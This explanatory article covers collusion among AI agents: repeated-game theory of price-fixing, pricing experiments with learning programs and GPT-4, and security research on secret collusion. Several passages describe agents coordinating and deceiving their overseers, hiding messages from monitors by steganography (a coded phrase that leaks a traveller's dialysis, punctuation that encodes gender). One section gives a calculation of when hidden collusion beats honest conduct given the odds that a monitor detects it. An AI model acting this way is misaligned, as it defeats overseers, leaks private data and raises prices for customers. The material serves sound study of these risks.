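# Collusion and data leaks between communicating AI agents

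## What collusion means when AI agents exchange messages

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to read and write ordinary language. They act by operating other software to search, book, pay, change prices or send messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and affect or message one another.

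Collusion among agents is, roughly, cooperation that wrongs somebody outside the group. Economists have studied collusion between firms for decades and define it fairly precisely. AI security researchers adopted the word more recently and mean something different by it, but the two meanings overlap enough that they are easy to confuse.

### Why firms connect their agents

A single firm may put many agents on one job. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the likely reasons: the job has parts that must happen separately and at the same time, it is too complex for one agent, or the firm wants the work to continue if one agent fails. In other systems, the agents have different deployers (the people or firms that put them to work and set their tasks). These agents are usually connected because their tasks require it. For example, an AI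 personal assistant can't arrange a lunch date without dealing with whatever manages the other person's calendar.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) covers trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and assistants that arrange appointments between their users. It defines a multi-agent system broadly, as agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact "either through direct communication channels or by modifying shared environments". Including shared environments matters for prices because posting a rate on a public web page changes a shared environment, and every rival's agent can read that rate.

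A traditional booking interface accepts only a date and a rate. Agents built on language models exchange free text, which lets them handle requests that nobody planned for. Free text can also include content that neither agent's owner would have allowed, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count secret collusion among the threats it brings.

Suppose two rival hotels, the Harbour and the Station, stand on the same street. Each has a pricing agent that resets the hotel's nightly rate several times a day. A booking service connected to both hotels has its own agent, which shows their rates and places bookings. A traveller has an assistant that stores her calendar and health details, including her need for dialysis three times a week. She asks it to find her a room near a clinic.

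A channel is any path that carries information from one agent to another, and these four agents have several. The assistant and the booking agent exchange messages. The booking agent fetches each hotel's rates through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. The booking service keeps a memory of past requests. If the hotels' agents can read that memory, something the assistant wrote on Monday can reach the Station's agent on Thursday. Both hotels also publish their rates, and each pricing agent reads the other hotel's. So the published rates and the booking service link the two pricing agents even if they never message each other.

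### Collusion between firms

Suppose that 100 euros is the competitive rate on this street. With the other hotel at 100, neither hotel can earn more by changing its own rate alone. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, observes that competing firms in this position "leave money on the table". If both hotels charged 130, both would earn more, and their guests would pay for it. But neither can get there by itself, because a hotel at 130 next door to a hotel at 100 loses too many guests. Economists call a price above the competitive level supracompetitive. (The competitive level need not equal cost. A hotel with a sea view can charge extra for it without anyone's help.)

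Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, follow the usual division of collusion into explicit and tacit. In explicit collusion, rivals reach an agreement by communicating, such as through secret meetings or written terms. In tacit collusion, they watch and match one another's moves without communicating directly. If the Harbour's agent writes "let us both hold 130 through August" and the Station's agent accepts, the collusion is explicit. If the agents exchange no such message, but the Station's agent follows the Harbour up to 130 and stays there because every earlier price cut led to a cut in return, the collusion is tacit. The guest pays 130 in both cases, but how competition law treats the arrangement depends largely on how the hotels reached it.

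What the explicit and tacit forms share, on Harrington's account, is a mechanism. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that "embody a reward–punishment scheme": rivals reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for leaving. His simplest example, with the hotels' numbers put in, is a rule that each pricing agent might follow:

- On the first night, charge 130.
- On any later night, charge 130 if both hotels have charged at least 130 on every night so far.
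- Otherwise, charge 100.

If both agents follow this rule, guests only ever see a price of 130, because the threat of a drop to 100 deters undercutting. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract with no court behind it, so the hotels have to enforce it themselves. The penalty must be severe enough to make undercutting unprofitable. It must also be credible, meaning that each hotel would find it worthwhile to carry out the price cut once the other had broken the rule. The hotels also need some mutual understanding, since the rule is only profitable for a hotel that expects its rival to follow it too.

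High prices alone aren't collusion. Harrington's counterexample is a group of firms that lobby the government for a price floor. If the two hotels obtained a legal minimum of 130, their guests would pay the same as under the rule above, but the high rate would come from regulation, and neither hotel would be threatening the other.

### High prices without a threat

A looser definition is now common in work on pricing software, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer adopt it in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They take it from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, who speak of algorithmic collusion whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes and no human designed them to do so. Harrington, mentioned above, and his co-authors thought it premature to define the term precisely, so they offered this broad version for the time being. It suits Fish and colleagues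 because their pricing agents run on language models. Researchers can measure the prices these agents set, but they cannot inspect the models to determine whether they contain a rule for punishing rivals.

When prices rise without any punishment, whether that counts as collusion depends on the definition. Suppose both hotels install a simple learning program called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". For each rate it might charge, the program takes the average profit from that rate so far and adds a bonus, which is larger for rates it has seldom tried. It then charges the rate with the highest total. It keeps no record of what the other hotel charged, so it can't follow a rule like "if the Station cuts, cut back".

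Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, review earlier experiments in which two such programs nevertheless reached supracompetitive prices. When profits carried little random noise, the two copies drifted into trying prices in step. A program that only tries 130 on nights when its rival also tries 130 will record 130 as a fine rate, and it rarely finds out what undercutting would have earned. By the definition of Abada and co-authors the hotels' programs are colluding. By Harrington's they aren't. (In the experiments that Bichler and colleagues ran themselves, the effect needed every seller to run the same version of the program. Prices fell to the competitive level when sellers used different ones.)

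Economists who find this pattern disagree on what to call it. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms that consider only the present period and choose their pricing programs independently. The model rules out every channel for explicit or implicit collusion, yet prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels. The title follows Harrington's usage in not calling this collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that a different kind of learning program can settle permanently on high prices without any punishment, and calls the result "naive collusion".

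The definition matters because the presence of a threat affects whether the high price will last. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) quotes the economists Calvano and co-authors, who write that collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices". They argue that a reward–punishment scheme shows that the high price is an equilibrium, a state that no firm gains by leaving. Without such a scheme, a high price may only mean that the software has failed to find the best strategy.

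*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs trained with one standard method reached profit gains of more than 80 per cent within about 5,000 periods, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is a monopolist's profit. The programs priced high whatever the rival did, so any competitor could exploit them by undercutting.

A practical test for this, which also works on the hotels, is to force the Station's agent down to 110 for one night and watch how the Harbour responds. If the Harbour drops its own rate the next day and the Station ends up worse off for having cut, there was a punishment. If the Harbour stays at 130 all month while its guests walk across the street, there wasn't one. The test can miss real harm because, as *Learning to Charge More* points out, supracompetitive prices don't always depend on punishment. A separate paper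 led by Abada, which Bichler and colleagues quote, similarly argues that the price is what harms customers, whatever policy or learning method produced it.

Sellers can also keep prices high without making threats or mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* studies a seller that commits to a learning program with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that in the long run it does about as well as the best single price would have done in hindsight. A second seller then maximises its profit against that program, and prices end up near the monopoly level. These high prices can last, because for some pairs of strategies that contain no threats, neither seller would gain by switching.

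The outcome definition seems better for asking whether customers are paying too much, while Harrington's is better for asking whether the firms are doing anything that resembles an agreement. The outcome definition also misses some cartels. If the two hotel managers agree on 130 over dinner and have the rule written into both agents, they have formed a cartel, but it isn't algorithmic collusion as Abada and co-authors define it, because humans designed the result.

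### Agents that get around their designer's rules

In the security literature, *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes two dangers that arise when groups of communicating agents solve joint tasks. The agents may share information without authorisation, or they may coordinate in other unwanted ways. In both cases, agents use their channels in ways their deployers didn't intend. Private data and price-fixing are discussed together because a hotel agent can propose a rate to its rival over the same kind of channel that an assistant can use to pass on a diagnosis.

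Their model gives every possible group of agents its own channel. A message on it reaches all members of the group at once, and each member can see that the others received it, as in a shared message log. The four agents in the hotel example would have eleven channels with two or more members: six pairs, four groups of three, and one channel for everybody. A monitor watches for unwanted behaviour. In the weaker version, it can read every channel. In the stronger version, it can also inspect each agent's internal state and rerun the agent to see how it responds. Few real arrangements allow nearly this much access. In the hotel example, each of the four deployers sees only its own side of the traffic.

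Motwani and colleagues split the designer's overall goal $g$ for the system into an objective $g_o$ and conditions $g_c$ on how the agents may reach it. They treat collusion as coordination that departs from what the designer intended. Agents that do well on $g_o$ by secretly breaking $g_c$ can therefore still be colluding.

In their example, two agents assess a job candidate, one from the written application and the other from the interview transcript. The agents' objective is to judge the candidate's suitability accurately, on the condition that the judgement does not reflect gender or ethnicity. A human checks the text for any mention of either. If the historical data were biased so that the agents scored better on the objective by using a candidate's gender, their best strategy would be to use it where the human wouldn't notice, for instance through small shifts in punctuation that a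 language model can detect but a person can't. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one in this way is called steganography.

Collusion in this sense does not require agents to intend to deceive anyone. Motwani and colleagues say it might arise merely because agents are optimised towards a badly specified objective and communication can make their task easier. Leaving intent out of the definition is useful because, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes, it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense.

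Later work emphasizes concealment more. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, in the version the same team presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, defines secret collusion as a form of deception in which agents use steganography to hide the true nature of their interactions from oversight. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion more compactly as two or more agents secretly coordinating in ways that depart from the system designer's intended rules and benefit the agents at others' expense. It also allows for tacit collusion, in which coordination arises from shared incentives without any messages.

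### Who is wronged

In the economic sense, collusion harms customers and benefits the owners of the colluding agents. In Motwani and colleagues' sense, it wrongs the designer or overseer whose rules the agents have defeated, whether or not that person loses money. Economists also study rivals that are supposed to compete, whereas security researchers often study teammates. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, examines agents that are meant to cooperate fully, some of which have hidden objectives of their own.

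A definition by Foxabbott and co-authors, described in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), would cover both senses. Under it, agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. The definition doesn't require secrecy or intention, because the harm is the same without them. The victim can be a guest, a designer or an outsider. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion* mentions a case in which the victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

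Nearly every bargain leaves somebody worse off. When the assistant books the last room at the Station, the traveller and the hotel gain, but the next traveller loses. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion* deals with this problem by letting an external party decide which actions count as harmful. That seems right as far as it goes, but the answer then depends entirely on who that party is.

The definitions differ on whether the hotel agents are colluding. Suppose each owner has told its pricing agent only to maximise long-run profit. The agents read each other's published rates, settle at 130 euros, and respond to any cut by cutting their own rates. Guests pay 30 euros a night too much. This meets all of Harrington's conditions, so an economist would call it collusion. Motwani and colleagues would not, because neither agent has broken an instruction or hidden anything, and both owners are pleased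 with the result.

That verdict depends on whose rules we use, though. "The designer" is clear when one firm runs the whole system, but this street has four deployers. If the booking service's terms forbid hotels to coordinate their rates through it, and the pricing agents have been reading each other's rates there, the agents have broken the booking service's rules even though they followed their owners'.

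In the opposite case, the traveller's assistant has rules that forbid it to pass on health details, and the booking service forbids its own agent to collect them. Over many bookings, the two agents have nonetheless settled on a stock phrase, "a quiet room on a low floor", to mean dialysis, because bookings that contain it fail less often. Neither company's logs show anything wrong. This is secret collusion in the full sense, but an economist would not call it collusion, because no rivals are involved and no price has changed. If the assistant had instead written "she is on dialysis", it would have leaked her data without colluding, because it would have broken a rule by itself. Motwani and colleagues also address such leaks, under unauthorised sharing.

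Some conduct is collusion in both senses. If the hotels' owners had forbidden their agents to discuss rates with competitors, and the agents used the wording of a routine message to hide a proposal to charge 130, the agents would be wronging the guests and breaking their owners' rules. This would be true even though the owners would make more money, at least until someone noticed.

Some cooperation between rivals is not collusion in either sense. The Harbour's boiler fails one evening, and its agent asks the Station's agent for twelve rooms at the published rate. Both owners allow this kind of request, the guests get beds, and no price changes. But to answer, the Station's agent has to reveal that the hotel has at least twelve rooms free. If the two agents swapped that information every evening, each hotel would know on which nights the other was full and so had no reason to undercut it.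 Idowu and colleagues call telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem, and they warn that heavy penalties on all coordination would discourage the useful kind too. A flat ban on messages between rival hotels' agents would have prevented the Harbour's agent from requesting the rooms.

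## Why rivals collude and how communication helps them

Under Harrington's rule, the two hotels charge 130 euros until one undercuts that price, and then both return to 100. The rule works only if the hotels care enough about future nights. Economists calculate how much is enough with a repeated game, a model in which the same firms set prices repeatedly and can react to what happened before.

### How patient the hotels must be

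Profit here means what a hotel earns beyond what it would earn at the competitive rate. Suppose the monopoly rate, which a single owner of both hotels would choose, is 130 euros, and that at this rate the hotels together earn a profit of 100 a night and share it equally. Suppose also that guests see no difference between the hotels, and that each hotel has room for all of them. If one hotel charges 129, it takes nearly all the guests and earns about 100 in profit that night. The next day the other hotel's agent sees the cut, and both rates drop to the competitive level for good.

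The discount factor, written $\delta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a hotel values tomorrow's profit against today's. With a $\delta$ of 0.9, a profit of 50 tomorrow is worth 45 today. Let $V$ be the value of colluding forever. The hotel earns 50 tonight, and tomorrow it faces the same prospect again, so $V = 50 + \delta V$, which gives $V = 50/(1-\delta)$. Undercutting brings 100 tonight and nothing afterwards. Holding the high rate is at least as good when

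$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 100, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Most hotels would easily meet this condition. An interest rate of 5 per cent a year puts the nightly discount factor above 0.999. But $\delta$ also has to include the chance that the arrangement ends, for example because a third hotel opens. If each night has a one in ten chance of being the last, $\delta$ falls to about 0.9. A closing date that both hotels know in advance is much worse for them. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last night, so both hotels undercut then. They therefore have nothing to lose by undercutting the night before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night.

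More hotels make collusion harder. With $n$ hotels, each gets $100/n$ a night, but an undercutter still takes about 100. The condition becomes $\delta \ge 1 - 1/n$, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.8 with five hotels and 0.95 with twenty.

Slow detection also makes collusion harder. Suppose the Station publishes a rate of 130 but gives a private discount through a tour operator, and the Harbour finds out only after $k$ nights. The Station collects 100 on each of those nights, which is worth $100(1-\delta^k)/(1-\delta)$. This is no more than the $50/(1-\delta)$ it would get from colluding if $\delta^k \ge 1/2$. The threshold for $\delta$ is therefore 0.5 when $k = 1$, as before, about 0.71 when $k = 2$, and about 0.91 when detection takes a week. Two hotels with a $\delta$ of 0.6 could hold 130 if their agents saw each other's real sales every night, but not if they saw them every second night.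 A booking service whose memory both agents can read might let them see those sales nightly.

Very patient firms can collude despite long delays in detecting a price cut. If 5 per cent interest were their only reason to discount the future, the condition would hold even if a cut stayed secret for fourteen years. This is unrealistic because the formula assumes that every cut is eventually discovered and that nobody then doubts it. A hotel with empty rooms may never learn whether the cause was a neighbour's cheating or bad weather.

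### Telling a price cut from a slow week

George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats secret price cuts as the central problem for cartels. *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014) uses a version of his model in which firms can't observe their rivals' prices or sales, so a hotel, for example, would see only its own bookings.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, gave the firms slightly more information. All the firms see the market price, which falls when a rival secretly sells more but also when demand happens to drop, so a firm that sees a low price can't tell which happened. The firms therefore start a temporary price war whenever the price falls below a trigger level. They do this even though nobody has cheated, because if they ignored every low price, a firm could cheat without being punished.

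In the hotel example, let $\delta$ be 0.95, so that undisturbed collusion is worth 1,000 to each hotel. Suppose that a slump occurs by chance on one night in ten, and that a secret cut always looks like a slump to the other hotel. If every slump starts a permanent price war, collusion is worth only about 345 to each hotel. A two-night war is enough to deter cheating and leaves each hotel with about 844. If the war lasted only one night, the undercutter would still come out ahead. So even if neither hotel ever cheats, each loses about 156 to false alarms and would pay up to that much for a reliable way to tell a slump from a cut.

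### What messages add

None of this has involved messages. Awaya and Krishna observe that antitrust law distinguishes sharply between tacit and explicit collusion, while the theory of repeated games does not. Messages can still help the hotels collude in several ways.

Messages help the hotels choose a price. At a $\delta$ of 0.95, they can sustain 130, but they can also sustain 110 or 117, because at a lower rate the shared profit and the reward for undercutting shrink together. They don't have to split the profit equally either, since a hotel that receives only 5 of the 100 in profit would still keep to the deal. Both charging 100 forever is an equilibrium too. Without messages, the Harbour can propose 130 only by charging it, and if the Station takes four nights to follow, the Harbour is nearly empty for those nights. With messages, it can write "let us both hold 130 from Monday" without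 losing any bookings.

Messages can also expose cheating, even when nobody can check whether they are true. For a given discount factor, Awaya and Krishna find conditions under which firms that communicate earn nearly as much as a monopolist, while firms that don't communicate always earn less than a monopolist by at least some fixed amount. The result relies on firms' sales moving together while they all charge the high price and diverging when one cuts its price.

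Suppose that when both hotels charge 130, they are either both busy or both quiet on nine nights out of ten, and that every evening their agents send each other one word, "busy" or "quiet". If the Station secretly cuts its rate, it can no longer infer much from its own bookings about whether the Harbour is busy. It can send either word, but it has to guess which one will match the Harbour's. The words might then differ on four nights in ten instead of one, or about twelve nights a month instead of three. That is enough for the Harbour to act on, even though the hotels don't share any booking records.

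A third use of communication is to settle misunderstandings before they become price wars. Spector (2015) studies cartels whose members report their sales to one another and compare them with agreed market shares. If the Harbour takes 60 per cent of the guests in July when the deal was half, the hotels can steer guests to the Station in August instead of starting a price war. Spector finds that such reports can help a cartel even if all the private information becomes public later, and that efficient collusion is sometimes impossible without them. Repayment of this kind also makes excuses more believable. If the Station's agent posts 110 because of a software fault, it can explain that to the Harbour's agent, but it could send the same explanation after a deliberate cut. The explanation is more credible if the Station also steers guests back to the Harbour, because doing so costs it revenue.

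Antitrust authorities usually worry less about aggregate figures that a third party passes on, because the members of a cartel can't tell from them which firm cut its price. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) examines this reasoning with Stigler's model. The reasoning clearly fails for two hotels. If the booking service reports 90 guests on the street and the Harbour had 40, the Harbour can work out that the Station had 50. With five hotels, the total doesn't show which one cut its rate, but the punishment in the calculations above doesn't depend on knowing that, since every hotel drops its rate at once.

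More data isn't always better for a cartel, though. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* explains why some cartels keep information from their own members, even though the conventional view since Stigler is that transparency helps firms collude. Privacy can help when the members have divided up the market. Suppose the Harbour has agreed to leave conference guests to the Station. If the Harbour's agent learns that next week's conference guests will pay almost any rate, it knows that next week is a profitable time to break the deal.

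How much communication helps firms collude depends on the market. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) works through examples in which firms can reach collusive profits without communicating and others in which they would need to communicate. Two hotels that publish every rate need few messages to collude, but they would need more if they sold most of their rooms through private contracts.

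### What the repeated game leaves open

We can use the condition on $\delta$ to work out which prices could last once the hotels were charging them, but not whether two agents will reach those prices. When $\delta$ is 0.95, rates of 100, 117 and 130 all meet the condition, and an agent that tries rates at random may not settle on any of them.

The calculation also assumes that each hotel compares two streams of profit and chooses the larger. But a language model told to "maximise long-run profit" is given no discount factor, and a simple learning program may consider only tonight's takings. More generally, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time in every two-player game (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). So the existence of a collusive equilibrium is weak evidence that software will find it.

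Some theorists work in the other direction. They fix the pricing program and prove where it leads.

### High prices without threats

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (October 2025) explains why it may not be enough to require pricing programs that can't make threats, as a regulator might do if collusion depends on them.

The explanation relies on a stricter version of the no-regret guarantee. A hotel has swap regret if it would have earned more by replacing one of its rates with another every time it used that rate, for example by charging 115 on every night it charged 120. A no-swap-regret program guarantees that in the long run no such replacement would have earned more than a negligible amount extra per night. Two such programs playing each other settle into an equilibrium of the one-night game, where threats are useless because there is no later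 night on which to carry them out. Hartline and two graduate students applied this to markets in 2024 and showed that prices become competitive if both sellers use such programs.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues keep one of these programs and change the other seller. Suppose the Harbour runs a no-swap-regret program, while the Station draws its price each night at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the Harbour does. For simplicity, prices run from 0 to 1, the most that guests will pay, and rooms cost nothing to provide. The cheaper hotel gets all the guests, so competition would push the price close to 0.

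In the first example, the Station draws its price from a lottery in which every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the Harbour charges $p$, the Station is more expensive with probability $1-p$, so the Harbour earns $p(1-p)$ a night on average. The Harbour's program learns to charge 1/2, which maximizes this average at 1/4. The Station gets the guests on the half of nights when it draws a price below 1/2. Its average price on those nights is 1/4, so it earns 1/8 a night on average. Guests pay 3/8 on average, even though the Station only priced at random.

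A better lottery raises prices much further. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best one for markets with up to 200 possible prices and found that guests pay about 74 per cent of the monopoly price. It works roughly like this:

- The Station charges close to 1 on about 37 per cent of nights and spreads the other nights over lower prices.
- It chooses the spread so that the Harbour would earn almost the same, about 0.37 a night, at any price from 0.37 upwards. A slight tilt makes the top of that range the Harbour's best choice.
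- The Harbour's program learns to charge nearly 1 every night. It gets the guests on the Station's expensive nights, and the Station undercuts it on the others and also earns about 0.37.

Neither hotel has a reason to change. If the Harbour dropped its price to 0.6, it would win about 61 per cent of nights and still earn about 0.37. The Station can't do noticeably better against a no-swap-regret program with any other strategy, even one that reacts to the Harbour's prices. The Station's lottery can't contain a threat, because it stays the same whatever the Harbour does.

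The proofs cover two sellers who share a fixed number of customers. The 74 per cent figure comes from computation, and the theorems guarantee only far lower prices. The proof guarantees a seller that prices at random just under 1 per cent of the monopoly profit. Even so, prices end up well above the competitive level whenever the second seller earns at least what it would have earned by pricing at random. The first seller also shares in the profit, so it has little reason to replace its program.

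This poses a problem for Harrington's definition, and for the argument by Calvano and co-authors that high prices without punishment may only reflect a failure to optimise. Both hotels are optimising here, yet the Harbour would hardly react if someone forced the Station's price down for one night. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include strategies without explicit threats.

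Deterrence may not have disappeared completely, however. With the Harbour charging close to 1, the Station could earn almost 1 tonight by charging slightly less. It can't profitably do this every night, because the Harbour's program would learn to charge less too. But the program would barely change after a single night, while under Harrington's rule one cut brings the low price even if the Station returns to the high price the next day.

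Hartline doesn't think the example is collusion. "Collusion is a two-way thing," he told Quanta Magazine, and he argued that a single seller must always have some way of not colluding. In his review, he therefore judges each seller separately and calls it competitive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. The Harbour passes this test, but the Station fails badly because it earned 0.37 a night when constant undercutting would have earned almost 1 against the prices the Harbour actually charged.

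That shows which hotel's behaviour keeps the price up, but not that the hotel did anything wrong. Hartline concedes that a seller who deliberately commits to a high price looks the same as one who posts a high price out of ignorance. Aaron Roth, one of Collina's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that one way to have regret "is just to be kind of dumb", which historically hasn't been illegal. The strategy-based definition still describes one important way of keeping prices high, but a regulator can't treat the absence of punishment as proof that prices are competitive.

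### When hiding an agreement pays

Agents that do exchange messages may also gain by concealing what they agree. Motwani and colleagues make a short argument for this. They write each agent's objective as $J = g + h$, where $g$ is the main goal (say, a more valuable investment portfolio) and $h$ the side conditions (say, no fraud). They then compare honest conduct, open collusion and hidden collusion under two assumptions:

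- Collusion improves the main goal by the same amount whether or not it is hidden: $g(\text{hidden}) = g(\text{open}) > g(\text{honest})$.
- Agents lose on the side conditions only if somebody catches them, and nobody catches hidden collusion: $h(\text{hidden}) = h(\text{honest}) > h(\text{open})$.

From these they conclude that hidden collusion scores highest, honest conduct comes next and open collusion comes last.

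The first part of the ranking follows from the assumptions, because hidden collusion has the same $h$ as honest conduct and a higher $g$, so its total is higher. But the assumptions don't settle whether honest conduct beats open collusion. Suppose honest agents score 10 on the main goal and colluding agents score 14. If the penalty for getting caught is 6, open collusion scores 8 and honest conduct ranks higher, as Motwani and colleagues say. If the penalty is 3, open collusion scores 11, and the agents do better by colluding openly than by being honest. The full ranking holds only if the penalty exceeds the gain from collusion, a condition that they don't state.

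Their assumption that hidden collusion is never caught is also a strong one. Let $q$ be the probability that a monitor detects it. Its expected score is then $14 - q \times \text{penalty}$, and it beats honest conduct only if

$$\text{gain} > q \times \text{penalty}.$$

With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 6, hidden collusion is worthwhile if $q$ is below two thirds. With a penalty of 40, it is worthwhile only if $q$ is below one tenth. Open collusion is the case where $q = 1$. A designer can therefore discourage hidden collusion with better monitoring, a larger penalty or a smaller gain, but raising the penalty has no effect if $q$ is zero.

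Like the condition on $\delta$, this inequality describes what would be profitable, and agents may not find it. It also compares what the agents earn when they all behave the same way, so it fits teammates better than rivals. Two hotels may both prefer a hidden agreement at 130 to honest competition, but each would still like to undercut the other tonight, so their agreement has to withstand that temptation as well as the monitor.

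Monitoring makes undercutting more tempting. If there is a probability $q$ each night that somebody exposes the agreement and ends it, future profits from colluding are worth less to both hotels, and the original condition becomes $\delta(1-q) \ge 1/2$. For hotels with a $\delta$ of 0.6, a one in five chance of exposure lowers the left side to 0.48, so each hotel would do better to undercut at once, even if exposure carried no fine.

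## Pricing experiments in which agents cannot talk

Researchers put agents into a simulated market and record the prices they charge. In this section's experiments, the agents can't message each other, so each affects the others only through its prices.

Most of these experiments use a market that Calvano and co-authors set up in 2020. Two sellers each offer one product that costs 1 to make. The products are close substitutes, so a seller that charges a little less than its rival gains many customers, though not all of them. Out of every 100 potential customers, seller 1 gets

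$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator accounts for people who buy from neither. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92, which is 31 per cent higher. The gap is almost the same for the two hotels, where the competitive price is 100 euros and the monopoly price is 130 euros, so a price 22 per cent above the competitive level in these experiments corresponds to a room at 122 euros.

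At the monopoly price, each seller earns about 34 a period, compared with 22 at the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 41. Under the condition from the previous section, the threat of returning permanently to the competitive price would deter such a cut whenever $\delta$ is above roughly 0.39.

Calvano and co-authors ran this market with Q-learning, an older method in which a program fills in a table by trial and error. Each row is a situation, here the two prices from the last period, and each column is a price to charge next. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program moves the entry it just used part of the way towards the sum of the profit it earned and the discounted value of the best entry in the new row. It often tries random prices at first, then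 does so less and less. Two of these programs ended up at supracompetitive prices. They answered a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, much like the punishment in Harrington's definition.

Fish and colleagues argue that real firms may not end up colluding this way, because training takes very long and competitors can easily exploit the trained programs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows the 2020 procedure and counts training as finished only when the program's preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. A hotel that changed its rate four times a day would need 68 years to complete that many periods. Other economists, whose work is reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), suspect that the high prices arise by accident because the programs explore too little.

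The first objection does not apply to language models, because they can set prices without extra training. Some language models are still open to the second objection.

### GPT-4 with two sets of instructions

Fish and colleagues put two agents built on GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, into this market for 300 periods at a time. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller.

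In each period, an agent sees its own cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It also sees two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that it wrote in the previous period, because the model retains nothing between periods on its own. It doesn't see the demand formula, and nobody tells it that its competitor is a computer.

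Both versions of the instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Neither suggested matching the competitor's prices, punishing the competitor or avoiding a price war.

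Both versions led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 periods, over 21 runs each. With the second version, the average price was 1.69, about 15 per cent above the competitive price, and profits were roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the first version, prices were clearly higher, some even above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

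When Fish and colleagues asked new agents with the first version whether undercutting usually sells more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials. The extra sentence in the second version therefore seems to have changed what agents paid attention to, not what they knew. This is a problem for a hotel owner, who could write either version without any thought of collusion.

The result held with random changes in demand, with products of unequal quality, and in a market where each seller used a different version. In that market both prices were still above the competitive level, but the agent with the second version charged less and earned more. An owner who tried both versions against a competitor using the first would therefore pick the second, which creates at least some pressure towards the lower of the two high prices.

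In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, with profits of about 27 per seller. These figures are well above the competitive level, but the profits are lower than the near-monopoly profits GPT-4 had earned with the same instructions.

Fish and colleagues also tested a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If two bidders both value an item at 10, competition should push both bids to about 10 and leave no profit. When the instructions included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below the item's value, and their profit averaged 11.5 per cent of that value. When the reminder was instead that higher bids win more often, the profit was 0.6 per cent. Changing the wording almost removed the problem in the auction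 but only reduced it in the pricing market.

### Fear of price wars

Some of the agents' plans refer to avoiding price wars, which may explain why they keep their prices up. But a model's explanation of its behaviour need not match what produced it, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text of the plans affected the agents' pricing.

The researchers returned to early periods of the finished runs, deleted the agent's plans and insights, and inserted one sentence about avoiding a price war. They then asked the agent for a price again, with the market history unchanged. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor, inserted in the same way, lowered it by 0.038. Since the insights were missing in both cases, their removal can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

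This is good evidence that the written plans influence the price. It's weaker evidence that fear of price wars accounts for most of the collusion, because the effect is small next to the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans contained the words "price war" or "pricing war". The inserted sentence had less effect on agents with the first version of the instructions. Fish and colleagues suggest that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing it down, which is plausible but hard to check.

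Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices. With the first version of the instructions, a competitor's price that was 10 cents lower was associated with an agent's price about 1 cent lower in the next period, and the effect then faded. With the second version, the agent's price was about a fifth of a cent lower. They call this consistent with a reward–punishment scheme.

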